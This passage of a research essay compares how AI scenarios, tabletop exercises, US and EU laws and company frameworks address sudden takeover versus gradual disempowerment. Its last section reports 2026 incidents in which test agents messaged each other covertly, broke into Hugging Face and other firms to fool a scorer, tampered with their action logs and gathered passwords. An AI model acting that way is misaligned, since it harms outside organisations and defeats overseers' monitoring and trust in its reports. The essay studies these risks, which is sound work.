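In the race ending, people do lose influence without most of them noticing. December 2027 is probably the last month when humans have a plausible chance of controlling their future, but GDP is soaring and politics has become friendlier. Over the next two years, officials approve nearly everything the AI recommends, managers pretend to manage, and everyone else lives on a generous basic income. The killing starts about two and a half years after people lose control. Without the weapons and the plotting, this would look much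 like what Kulveit and colleagues describe, but happen far faster.

The cause is different, though. In *AI 2027*, catching one deceptive system, Agent-4, in time might have saved people. A reader who has learned to watch for such a system would not know what to look for in a slow disaster without one.

### What readers took from it

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for a podcast, reports that more than a million people read the scenario within weeks. US Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

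Critics could take this answer as evidence that readers learn more from the scenario about the race than about the danger of losing control. But Washington had treated China as its main technological rival for years, and Vance might have given the same answer without reading the scenario. He also discussed a pause, which is notable for a vice president. Nobody seems to have traced a government decision to *AI 2027*, so its influence on policy is less well documented than that of *WarGames*.

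A few days before speaking to Vance, Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo. *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025) opens with a string of questions, including when Skynet will be fully operational. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had spent over a year on a forecast that contains no Terminators, but the newspaper still introduced it with a reference to the films. The subtitle suggests that losing your job may be the best-case scenario, which makes unemployment, the start of the slow danger, sound like a good outcome.

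### Inviting correction

AI 2027 answers the charge that it fixes readers on one storyline by arguing that a definite story is easier to correct than a vague warning. It invited people who disagreed to write their own versions and offered thousands of dollars in prizes. It also argues that concrete predictions let everyone check years later who was right.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doubts that a disease could spread silently around the world if laboratories everywhere were sequencing viruses in real time. He adds that a civilisation with the story's advanced technology could easily install such defences. He also wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own computers and is loyal to them. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, an online discussion of his essay, Kokotajlo replies that in the race ending nobody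 ever works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Lifland thinks it matters more whether people can tell a loyal AI from a disloyal one. Each can name the step the others doubt, which would be much harder if Kokotajlo had only warned that AI might take over.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, compares the organisation's own forecasts for 2025 with what happened. The table gives some of the results.

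| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 at the latest |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

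Across all the numerical forecasts, the authors estimate that progress was about 65% as fast as in the story. Another way of averaging gives 75%, but they chose the less flattering figure. The fast part of the story starts about 21 months after publication and ends about 33 months after it. Dividing by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, which would put it between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expect growth in computing power to slow, so they move this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

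This is unusually honest for people who forecast disasters, but they graded themselves, and only on 2025, the part of the story they considered best grounded. The results show they had a reasonable idea of how quickly AI would improve. The results don't show whether an AI would deceive its makers, or whether a committee would allow it. The same technical progress could just as easily lead to gradual disempowerment.

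Corrections have also mostly stayed close to the original plot. Critics have argued about the speed of progress and the weapon. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong American rivals only a month behind it, but the danger is still that AIs take control.

*AI 2027* leaves out a slower future for a reason Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Sceptics expect shortages of computing power to hold back AI research, and factories and regulation to hold back automation, so that change takes decades. Alexander replies that smarter researchers will make better use of the computers they have, as human researchers already do. If he is right, AI could become superintelligent before wages and tax revenues had changed much. A reader who expects the bottlenecks to hold has less reason to worry about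 the *AI 2027* scenario and more reason to worry about the slow danger.

### Playing out a crisis

Exercises, like written scenarios, may fix people on one course of events. Players can change the story, but the organisers decide who the players are, what has already gone wrong when they sit down and how much time they have.

In Intelligence Rising, a game first developed by researchers in 2018, players act for governments and AI companies competing to build more powerful systems. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, covers 43 games played over about four years, up to July 2024. Players often negotiated international agreements, which then came under strain, and unexpected crises could change the direction of a game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that races to build AI are destabilising, that countries need to cooperate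 to avoid catastrophe, and that cybersecurity matters a great deal.

These conclusions are plausible, but they come from structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators rather than from measurements of the players. The rules also make some findings more likely, since people who play rival governments and companies will probably race, whatever their real counterparts would do. A game covers years of imagined time, so it could in principle include a gradual loss of influence. But because the players represent institutions that are gaining power, they may not notice if voters and workers are losing theirs.

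RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are shorter. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most mental work. Rich Girven of RAND reports 52 runs in about a year, using nine crisis scenarios and taking more than 1,400 player-hours. Each run lasts two hours, so the average is about 13 players per run. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. On its website, in *"Day After" AGI Games*, RAND now puts the total number of simulations in the hundreds.

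Players act as senior US officials who meet to advise the president on how to respond. According to RAND, every scenario presents both an "acute crisis" for national or economic security and a sign that the world is on the way to transformative AI. In Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, for example, a simulated national security adviser leads the discussion.

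Players ask for different measures in different crises. In Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, players prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, stronger critical infrastructure, and a detailed plan written before the crisis. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, propose monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities, better biological surveillance, and more intelligence work. Of these measures, biological surveillance does almost nothing against gradual disempowerment, and stronger infrastructure probably does the most, provided that it includes the ability to keep essential services running without AI.

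A two-hour exercise that begins with an emergency can hardly show a slow loss of influence. Officials might rely more on AI to manage the crisis, and an organiser could ask them how they would stop relying on it afterwards. But the exercise ends when they have made their recommendations, so nobody has to face the consequences. Girven lists economic disruption among the crises, which is closer to the slow danger, but even then the players respond to a shock that somebody has already noticed.

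European officials have played a similar game. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The exercise had only two turns. The state's dependence on a model it had supported might have come up, but the ministers' urgent problem was the criminals.

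Canada tried a longer format in the spring of 2025, when the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, held a full-day exercise with participants from government, universities and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes the findings as preliminary but recommends that governments immediately start assessing and addressing the most challenging scenarios. A full day gives people more time to discuss gradual change, but an exercise about national security is likely to favour threats that security agencies already handle.

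Organisers often assume that tabletop exercises are useful even if the real crisis turns out differently. *Constructing a Table Top Exercise*, a guide from NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited centre in Latvia, makes this claim on the grounds that players practise skills, become more aware of risk and get to know one another. That seems reasonable for emergencies, in which it helps to know whom to call. But the guide offers no measurements to support its general claim, and Britain's unfinished pandemic exercises show that people can know what to do and still not do it.

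The AI exercises leave the same doubt. People who agree to spend an afternoon playing out the day after AGI probably already take AGI seriously, so any concern they show at the end may not come from the exercise. Organisers also rarely publish what players did in the following year. RAND has hundreds of sessions to fill, so it could randomly invite people to play either now or in a year, and compare what the two groups have done about AI just before the second group plays. Until somebody does this, the games show what people recommend in a particular crisis, but little about whether they prepare for it.

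### Scenarios without a crisis

Some newer written scenarios give slow change more room. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five futures with two endings each. The futures differ in whether AI improves quickly or gradually, and in whether one organisation or many control it. Ten endings are less likely than one to leave readers focused on a single disaster, but they are harder to remember, and nobody seems to have compared what readers take from scenarios with one ending and scenarios with several. In the report, "gradual" describes the progress of the technology. People could lose influence gradually even if AI improves fast, or keep it if AI improves slowly.

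Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040*, posted online in 2025, comes closer to gradual disempowerment. Laine assumes that engineers mostly succeed in making AI do what its owners want, so his scenario has no villain like the one film-makers added to *WALL-E*. He follows what happens to work, wealth and politics.

Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project has also written a slower story, *AI 2040* (July 2026), which is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China sign a treaty that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and ten years of careful work follow instead of a sudden crisis. By the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), while a "Citizen's Dividend" helps make the average person about 200 times richer over the decade.

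This is a good test case for what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people grow rich and still lose their say. The plan is meant to spread power widely and keep the changes reversible, but its state dividend is the kind of remedy that Kulveit and colleagues doubt. One commenter on the authors' blog points out that the plan omits a government takeover of the AI companies, although the government has legal powers it could use and public anger would give it a motive. Another commenter, in a discussion that Tremlett (2026) opened under the title *AI 2040*, struggles to see who such scenarios are for, given how little politicians know or care about the subject.

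No organisation seems to have published a tabletop exercise built around gradual disempowerment, so there is no evidence of how it would affect players. A short session could still show gradual change. For example, a two-hour session could have eight turns, each representing five years, and in every turn the players could save money by handing over to AI a tenth of the government work that people still do. After 40 simulated years, people would be doing about 43% (0.9^8) of the original work, though no single turn would have looked dramatic. The organiser could then announce that an AI supplier has raised its prices or changed its terms, and ask the players to take one service back. They would find out whether anyone still knew how to run it.

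Like the designers of a race game, the organiser of an exercise on gradual disempowerment would decide much of the result in advance, in this case by making automation advantageous in every turn. She would also struggle to tell the players what they should have done. The conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment* states that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. RAND can end a session about a cyberattack by asking officials which capabilities to build and which plans to write. An exercise on gradual disempowerment would more likely leave them with a list of decisions they had found impossible to reverse, and somebody would then have to work out which of those a government should avoid making.

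## What AI policy and research prepare for

Some imagined AI disasters are now in law. Legislators in California and New York have defined a "catastrophic risk" from AI, the European Union lists dangers for makers of the most powerful models to assess, and the leading AI companies publish lists of their own. Companies use these documents to decide what to test for, when to alert the authorities and when to hold a model back. The documents show fairly directly which disasters people are preparing for, but rarely show why.

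### One incident and more than 50 people

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it obliges developers with revenue above $500 million a year to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, "arising from a single incident". During that incident the model must also be doing one of three things:

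- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A gradual loss of human influence does not meet any part of this definition. There is no single incident. People lose their jobs, and later their say over the government, but they are not killed or injured, and a weaker vote would be hard to count as property damage. The models do what their owners want, so they aren't evading anyone's control.

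Small harms can't be added together to meet the $1 billion threshold. If 1,000 firms each lost $10 million in separate failures of the same model, the total would be $10 billion, but no single incident would meet the threshold.

The definition also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". A state has good reasons not to regulate the federal government, but the exclusion matters for the slow danger. SB 53 would not apply if the federal government lawfully replaced its officials, soldiers and police with AI.

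California's SB 53 regulates a few companies, so it would be unfair to blame the state for not protecting democracy with it. But the legislature made the law's definition of catastrophic risk hard to widen. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

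SB 53 includes one reporting trigger that doesn't depend on any damage. A developer must report a model that deceives it to undermine the developer's monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Legislators can therefore write a law around a warning sign, but for gradual disempowerment someone would first have to identify one.

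The New York State Senate's amended text of the RAISE Act repeats the same definition almost word for word. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a text nearly identical to SB 53, and legislators then won back a few stronger measures. The two laws therefore largely reflect a single decision. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York also specifies that a fall in share value doesn't count as property damage, which rules out one of the few diffuse losses a lawyer might have tried to include.

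From 2028, the office that enforces New York's act must report every year on critical incidents and anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and it may recommend changes to any part of the act. An official worried about slow dangers could raise them in these reports.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, observe that policymakers in America and Europe are paying more attention to "loss of control". They cite SB 53, the EU code and a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. In SB 53 the phrase refers to a model that escapes from its developer or user. That definition doesn't cover gradual disempowerment, in which a society loses control because it can no longer manage without AI.

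### A longer list in Europe

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They are also expected to look for others.

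The fourth risk is broader than any in the American laws. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes it as the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers, and adds that it could undermine democratic processes. This covers part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear for culture and the state, but it assumes that a person or model is doing the manipulating. In their account, ideas can spread among AI systems without anybody trying to deceive people.

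The code comes closest to addressing gradual disempowerment in an appendix. When signatories draw up their own list of further risks, they are supposed to consider examples that include economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power. A company could add gradual disempowerment to its list if the risk is specific to the most capable models, has a significant effect on the European market and can spread at scale. It arguably meets all three conditions. The code also lists features that make a risk more likely to count. Gradual disempowerment has two of them, because it grows with the number of users and is difficult or impossible to reverse. It lacks another, speed, but a risk needn't have every feature.

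The weakness is that each company sets its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. A company that added gradual disempowerment would have to set its own threshold and hold itself to it, while its rivals could ignore the subject. The code's reporting duties don't help, because they apply only once there is a "serious incident", and companies must report, among other things, when it started and ended. A slow loss of influence would have no identifiable start date and might never end.

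Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, says the drafters went back and forth over what counts as a systemic risk. The first drafts included infringement of fundamental rights, which would have covered many slow, scattered harms. The final text still lists risks to these rights among its general types of risk, but not among the four that companies must always assess.

### What the companies test for

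Company frameworks came before the laws and influenced them. SB 53 begins by noting that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice. According to Chin, the tests that leading companies run before releasing a model mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists much the same three areas as its areas of consensus.

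OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which need not come from a single incident. Mass unemployment could in theory cause that much economic damage. But The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Gradual disempowerment is arguably plausible, severe and new, and it would meet the last criterion, since people who warn about it fear that it can't be undone. It fails on measurement because nobody can test a model before its release to find out how much political influence it will cause people to lose.

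OpenAI's April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework also removed a diffuse harm, persuasion, from the categories it tracks. In the first version, published in late 2023, the highest risk level for persuasion was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* announced a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most", and OpenAI explained that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm.

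Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna, who works on AI policy, as saying that OpenAI was "shifting its approach". The blogger thezvi agreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but thought OpenAI should still test for it. Removing persuasion from the framework matters especially for gradual disempowerment, because it was the only category that came near the cultural side of that danger.

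OpenAI has since returned to persuasion in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it meets its legal duties in California and Europe. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, including election interference and attempts to undermine democratic processes. It defines three levels of capability for each of the first three risks but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI argues that watching how people use a model after its release may work better than testing it beforehand, which is reasonable, since an influence campaign depends on who runs it. The levels for loss of control describe models that are increasingly good at complex work and at hiding what they are doing. At the top level, a model outperforms the best human experts and no monitor can reliably catch it. An honest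 model that did everyone's job would meet only the first of those two conditions.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for helping people make weapons and for automating AI research, but none for persuasion.

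| Document | Dangers named | Threshold | Could a slow loss of influence meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Weapons, unsupervised attacks and crimes, evading control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | The same, with share prices excluded | No, unless legislators amend it |
| EU code of practice | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation, plus any others a company identifies | Each company sets its own | Only if a company adds it |
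| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | In theory on damage, but nobody can measure it in a model |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident | Only in part, through manipulation |
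| Anthropic's policy (2025 version) | Weapons, automated AI research | Levels of model capability | No |
| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, deceptive models | Levels of model capability | Only in part, through manipulation |

These frameworks lead to action. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This means that, given the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The designation obliged OpenAI to add stronger safeguards. By then OpenAI was already revising its rules, as Constantin (2026) had reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The new monitoring, which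 protects against models that break out, requires about 20% extra computing power, a large expense for any company.

Some of this protection might also help against the slow danger. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training models without live internet access and having teams of its strongest models try to escape. Neither would do anything against gradual disempowerment. OpenAI also checks whether its monitors can follow a model's reasoning, which could be more useful because an official who can see why an AI recommended something has a better chance of overruling it. The slower releases that OpenAI acknowledges as a drawback of its new requirements may help most, since they would give everyone else more time to adapt. But the company can speed up again once it trusts its safeguards, whether or not anybody has adapted.

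### What the experts expect

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the closest thing to an official summary of expert opinion. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The 2026 edition treats loss of control as a malfunction, and its systemic risks are effects on the labour market and threats to human autonomy. Together these resemble gradual disempowerment, but the report doesn't focus on the link that Kulveit and colleagues draw from lost wages to lost political influence. Its chapter on autonomy is largely about individuals, for example whether relying on AI weakens their critical thinking.

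Surveys of researchers give a less lopsided picture than the laws do. In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked people who worked on AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability that each of several scenarios was the cause. The scenarios included a takeover by a superintelligent system, both parts of Christiano's story (the slow one and the one with influence-seeking AI), war, and misuse. About 75 people answered. They disagreed widely, many were unsure of their own estimates, and no scenario was the clear favourite. The survey predates both ChatGPT and the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, but it counts against the idea that specialists in 2021 could imagine only a robot revolt or something like it.

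In a larger survey in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Most of them build AI rather than study its dangers. More than half thought that six of the listed scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern, including misinformation, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality, which all develop fairly slowly. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to extinction or permanent disempowerment from advanced AI. The question combined the two outcomes, like the one at the Harvard talk, so the 5% doesn't show how likely researchers thought each one was.

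Nobody seems to have repeated the 2021 survey with gradual disempowerment as a separate option, though doing so would be cheap. It would also be worth asking the same people how they divide their working time, because their work may not match their beliefs.

Chin observes that arguments for a sudden takeover usually rest on the general reasoning that an AI would seek power whatever its goal, without spelling out how the takeover would physically happen. Writers on this risk have put less effort into concrete scenarios. If that is right, many specialists came to fear a takeover through an abstract argument and began writing detailed stories such as *AI 2027* afterwards, to explain a fear they already had. The laboratory experiments on vivid details would then explain the public's reaction better than the specialists'.

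### Where attention and money went

People who complain that talk of extinction distracts from present harms usually offer no data. In late 2023, an AI governance researcher who sympathized more with those worried about extinction looked for some, examining policies, internet searches, Twitter followers, charitable grants and the parallel with environmental campaigns.

Grants are the most concrete evidence that concern about extinction did not immediately cut off money for groups working on AI's present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year over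 the same period. The MacArthur Foundation raised its support for AI for the People from $100,000 to $175,000 a year. Ten American foundations also promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. However, the list shows no renewal of a $1 million MacArthur grant to the Distributed AI Research Institute, and foundations take months to change direction, so a later decline is possible.

Internet searches gave a weaker result. The researcher estimated how searches for 14 topics changed as searches about existential risk rose, controlling for general interest in AI. For ten topics, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Searches rose for the Algorithmic Justice League and for the linguist Emily Bender, a critic of the technology. They fell by about 0.3 standard deviations for copyright and about 0.1 for "AI ethics". The estimates assume that nothing else was driving both kinds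 of search, an assumption the researcher admits is false.

The evidence from politics was mixed too. President Biden's executive order addressed present harms, even though it came at the height of the debate about extinction. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November devoted three of its four discussions of risk to subjects connected with existential risk. The researcher counts this as only weak evidence that existential risk crowded out other concerns, because the organisers had explained that they chose dangers needing international agreement and thought other bodies were already dealing with the rest.

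The analysis fits with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about extinction didn't reliably reduce concern about present harms. But neither tests whether concern about extinction drew attention or funding away from gradual disempowerment. In 2023 the groups working on bias and surveillance were established, with staff, donors and an audience, and could defend their share. Gradual disempowerment had no comparable organisations whose income could be tracked, so grant records would not show whether concern about extinction had kept funding away from it.

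No one appears to have published a comparison of how much money or research goes to gradual disempowerment and to takeover. Large funders of AI safety publish many of their grants, so someone could sort them. But some grants might count for both, such as one to study whether people can follow an AI's reasoning. A researcher would have to set a rule for such cases in advance, and ideally two people would classify each grant independently.

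### Why the documents favour sudden events

Every law and framework in the table is better suited to a sudden event than to a slow change. Films don't explain this very well, although some officials do talk about *Terminator*. Nearly all the documents give a prominent place to weapons, where the danger is a person with an AI model, and killer robots appear in none of them. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, even though a machine that talks a man into doing what it wants is the plot of *Ex Machina*. Europeans and Americans also watch much the same films, yet the EU's list includes manipulation and mentions the concentration of power, while the American laws include neither.

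The films could still have influenced the documents more generally, by leading people to expect a disaster to be an event. This influence would be very hard to detect, because officials have several more ordinary reasons to look for events.

Safety tests can only cover what a company can measure. A company can check whether a model gives useful advice on making a virus, but not whether the model will weaken democracy. This explains OpenAI's treatment of persuasion fairly well. It dropped the category for failing its criteria, and when the law brought manipulation back, it still hadn't worked out any levels for it. But measurement can't be the whole explanation, because governments already measure parts of the slow danger, such as labour's share of national income, which they publish every year. The bigger problem is assigning blame, since nobody can attribute a fall of one percentage point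 in that share to a particular model, and a developer would rightly object to a fine for it.

Lawyers point out that a law needs a trigger, since a company has to know when it must report something. The trigger doesn't have to be an incident, though. SB 53 itself begins to apply when a model's training passes 10^26 operations and a company passes $500 million in revenue, levels that companies reach gradually. A legislature could use the same method for dependence on AI, for instance by requiring a public review once software makes more than a certain share of a department's decisions without a person checking them. The share would be arbitrary, as is the threshold of 50 people in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

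Each of these laws regulates the companies that build models, whereas most of Chin's remedies for gradual loss of control apply later, once people are using AI. Those remedies are the responsibility of labour ministries, competition authorities and parliaments, so some of the tilt may come from looking only at documents with "AI" in the title. Lobbying matters too. Route Fifty reports that California made significant changes to SB 53 at the request of AI developers, who had good reason to prefer a narrow definition.

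The last explanation is that the people drafting these documents think a takeover is the more serious danger. If they are right, the tilt reflects good judgement. Specialists appeared divided in the 2021 survey, but legislators may have listened to some more than others.

On this evidence, the problem of blame and the choice of whom to regulate explain most of the tilt in the laws and company frameworks, and fiction is at most a minor cause. This is a judgement about likelihood, because most of the explanations would lead us to expect the same documents.

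The EU's drafters published several versions of their code and received comments on them. A historian could get better evidence from those comments by finding out who objected to covering risks to fundamental rights, and on what grounds. If companies complained that they couldn't measure such risks, that would support the first explanation. If hardly anyone mentioned slow dangers, that would support the idea that nobody had thought of them.

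An experiment could better separate the causes. Researchers could ask several hundred legislative staff to divide a budget between AI dangers after a short briefing on gradual disempowerment. Half would receive a ready-made indicator and a model clause with the briefing, and half of each group would also watch a scene from a takeover film. If the indicator and clause changed how staff divided the budget and the film did not, that would support the practical explanations. If the film reduced funding for gradual disempowerment even among staff who had the model clause, that would be the best evidence yet for critics of such films. An afternoon's experiment would still be weak evidence about budgets that take a year to negotiate.

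Researchers are easier to study. Suppose a researcher attributes 30% of the risk of an AI catastrophe to gradual disempowerment but spends 5% of her time on it. Her beliefs can't explain the gap, though she could say whether she lacks a funder or a method. If she instead attributes 5% of the risk to it, her beliefs fully explain how she spends her time, and the question becomes where she got them. Fiction might have influenced them, but it would be hard to find researchers who had never heard of *Terminator* to compare her with.

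## AI incidents and the gradual handover of work

Laws and company frameworks describe disasters that nobody has seen. But in 2026, AI systems broke into the computers of real organisations, and evidence appeared of how much work AI companies had handed to their own models. Neither development has been a disaster, but they are the closest examples so far of a sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment, respectively.

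### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The models worked as agents, each carrying out a long series of actions on a computer without a person directing every step. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another. After the tests went wrong, it let three outside investigators spend six days on its premises. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

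According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They ran their own commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

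The agents appear to have attacked Hugging Face to help them cheat on a test, a less dramatic motive than the revolt a film might give them. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. Agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the work. They then concluded, from a published paper about the test, that an automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that stealing answers mattered less. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check that worried them, so they gained nothing.

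Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning, which models like these produce as they work, that the attack was outside their task, according to reports by METR and OpenAI. One hesitated over harming real infrastructure, then carried on after another agent posted the word "GO". Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined in. A few refused, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". Fortune (2026) had given a more reassuring account a month earlier, in late July. It reported that the agents might not have considered the work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

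The investigators also found that agents had tampered with the records of their own actions in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 records examined, though only in small and obvious tests. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the Redwood investigator's own summary, adds that the agents were trying to deceive the scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

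OpenAI chose the investigation's dates, agreed on its questions in advance, and could remove any information that wasn't already public, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The questions did not include whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances.

### Break-ins at other companies

Within two months, three other companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the dates. Condon (2026) describes OpenAI's later problems in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

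| Disclosed in 2026 | Company | What its agents did |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Attacked Hugging Face during a security test |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Broke into three organisations, which staff discovered by reviewing 141,000 test runs |
| 5 August | Meta | Broke into a company during a security test that a faulty set-up had left connected to the internet |
| 18 September | Google | Broke into three companies in May, during a security test |
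| 25 September | OpenAI | Went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites |

In the first four cases, people had asked the agents to practise attacking computers, and the agents attacked the wrong ones. The incidents involving government websites are more worrying in one respect, because there the agents were only supposed to be looking for information. The harm was slight. In one case they took facts that the Securities and Exchange Commission had already made public and posted them elsewhere on the internet.

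The incidents in the table also weaken the idea that people would notice a sudden danger at once. Google's break-ins happened two months before the attack on Hugging Face, but the public heard about them four months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Hugging Face caught its intruder but did not know whose it was until OpenAI came forward, five days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

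### How much this resembles a film

The agents coordinated, crossed boundaries that people had set and hid some of what they had done, as the machines in a film might. But they showed no hatred, and OpenAI's account mentions no plan to take power from people or to stop them from switching the agents off. *WarGames* is a better comparison than *Terminator*, because its computer nearly starts a nuclear war while trying to win what it treats as a game. But that computer can't tell the game from the war, whereas many of the agents wrote that Hugging Face was a real company and attacked it anyway.

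The attack looks much more like the takeover researchers discuss. OpenAI noticed that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. Researchers had used an abstract argument to predict that agents would gather resources this way, before any agents could do so on this scale.

The damage was small. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks more capable systems behaving in the same way could do far more harm, for example by disrupting the internet. His forecast doesn't require the agents to have new goals.

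OpenAI had weeks to prevent the attack, which took only a few days. Agents had been leaving one another notes during training since 12 May. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw some of this activity and also saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand that agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report as saying that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them.

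OpenAI also had software that monitors the models' reasoning and raises an alarm, but it wasn't running the software on these tests. It calculates that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. As with Exercise Alice, people had imagined roughly the right danger but had not finished preparing for it.

### Work that companies have handed over

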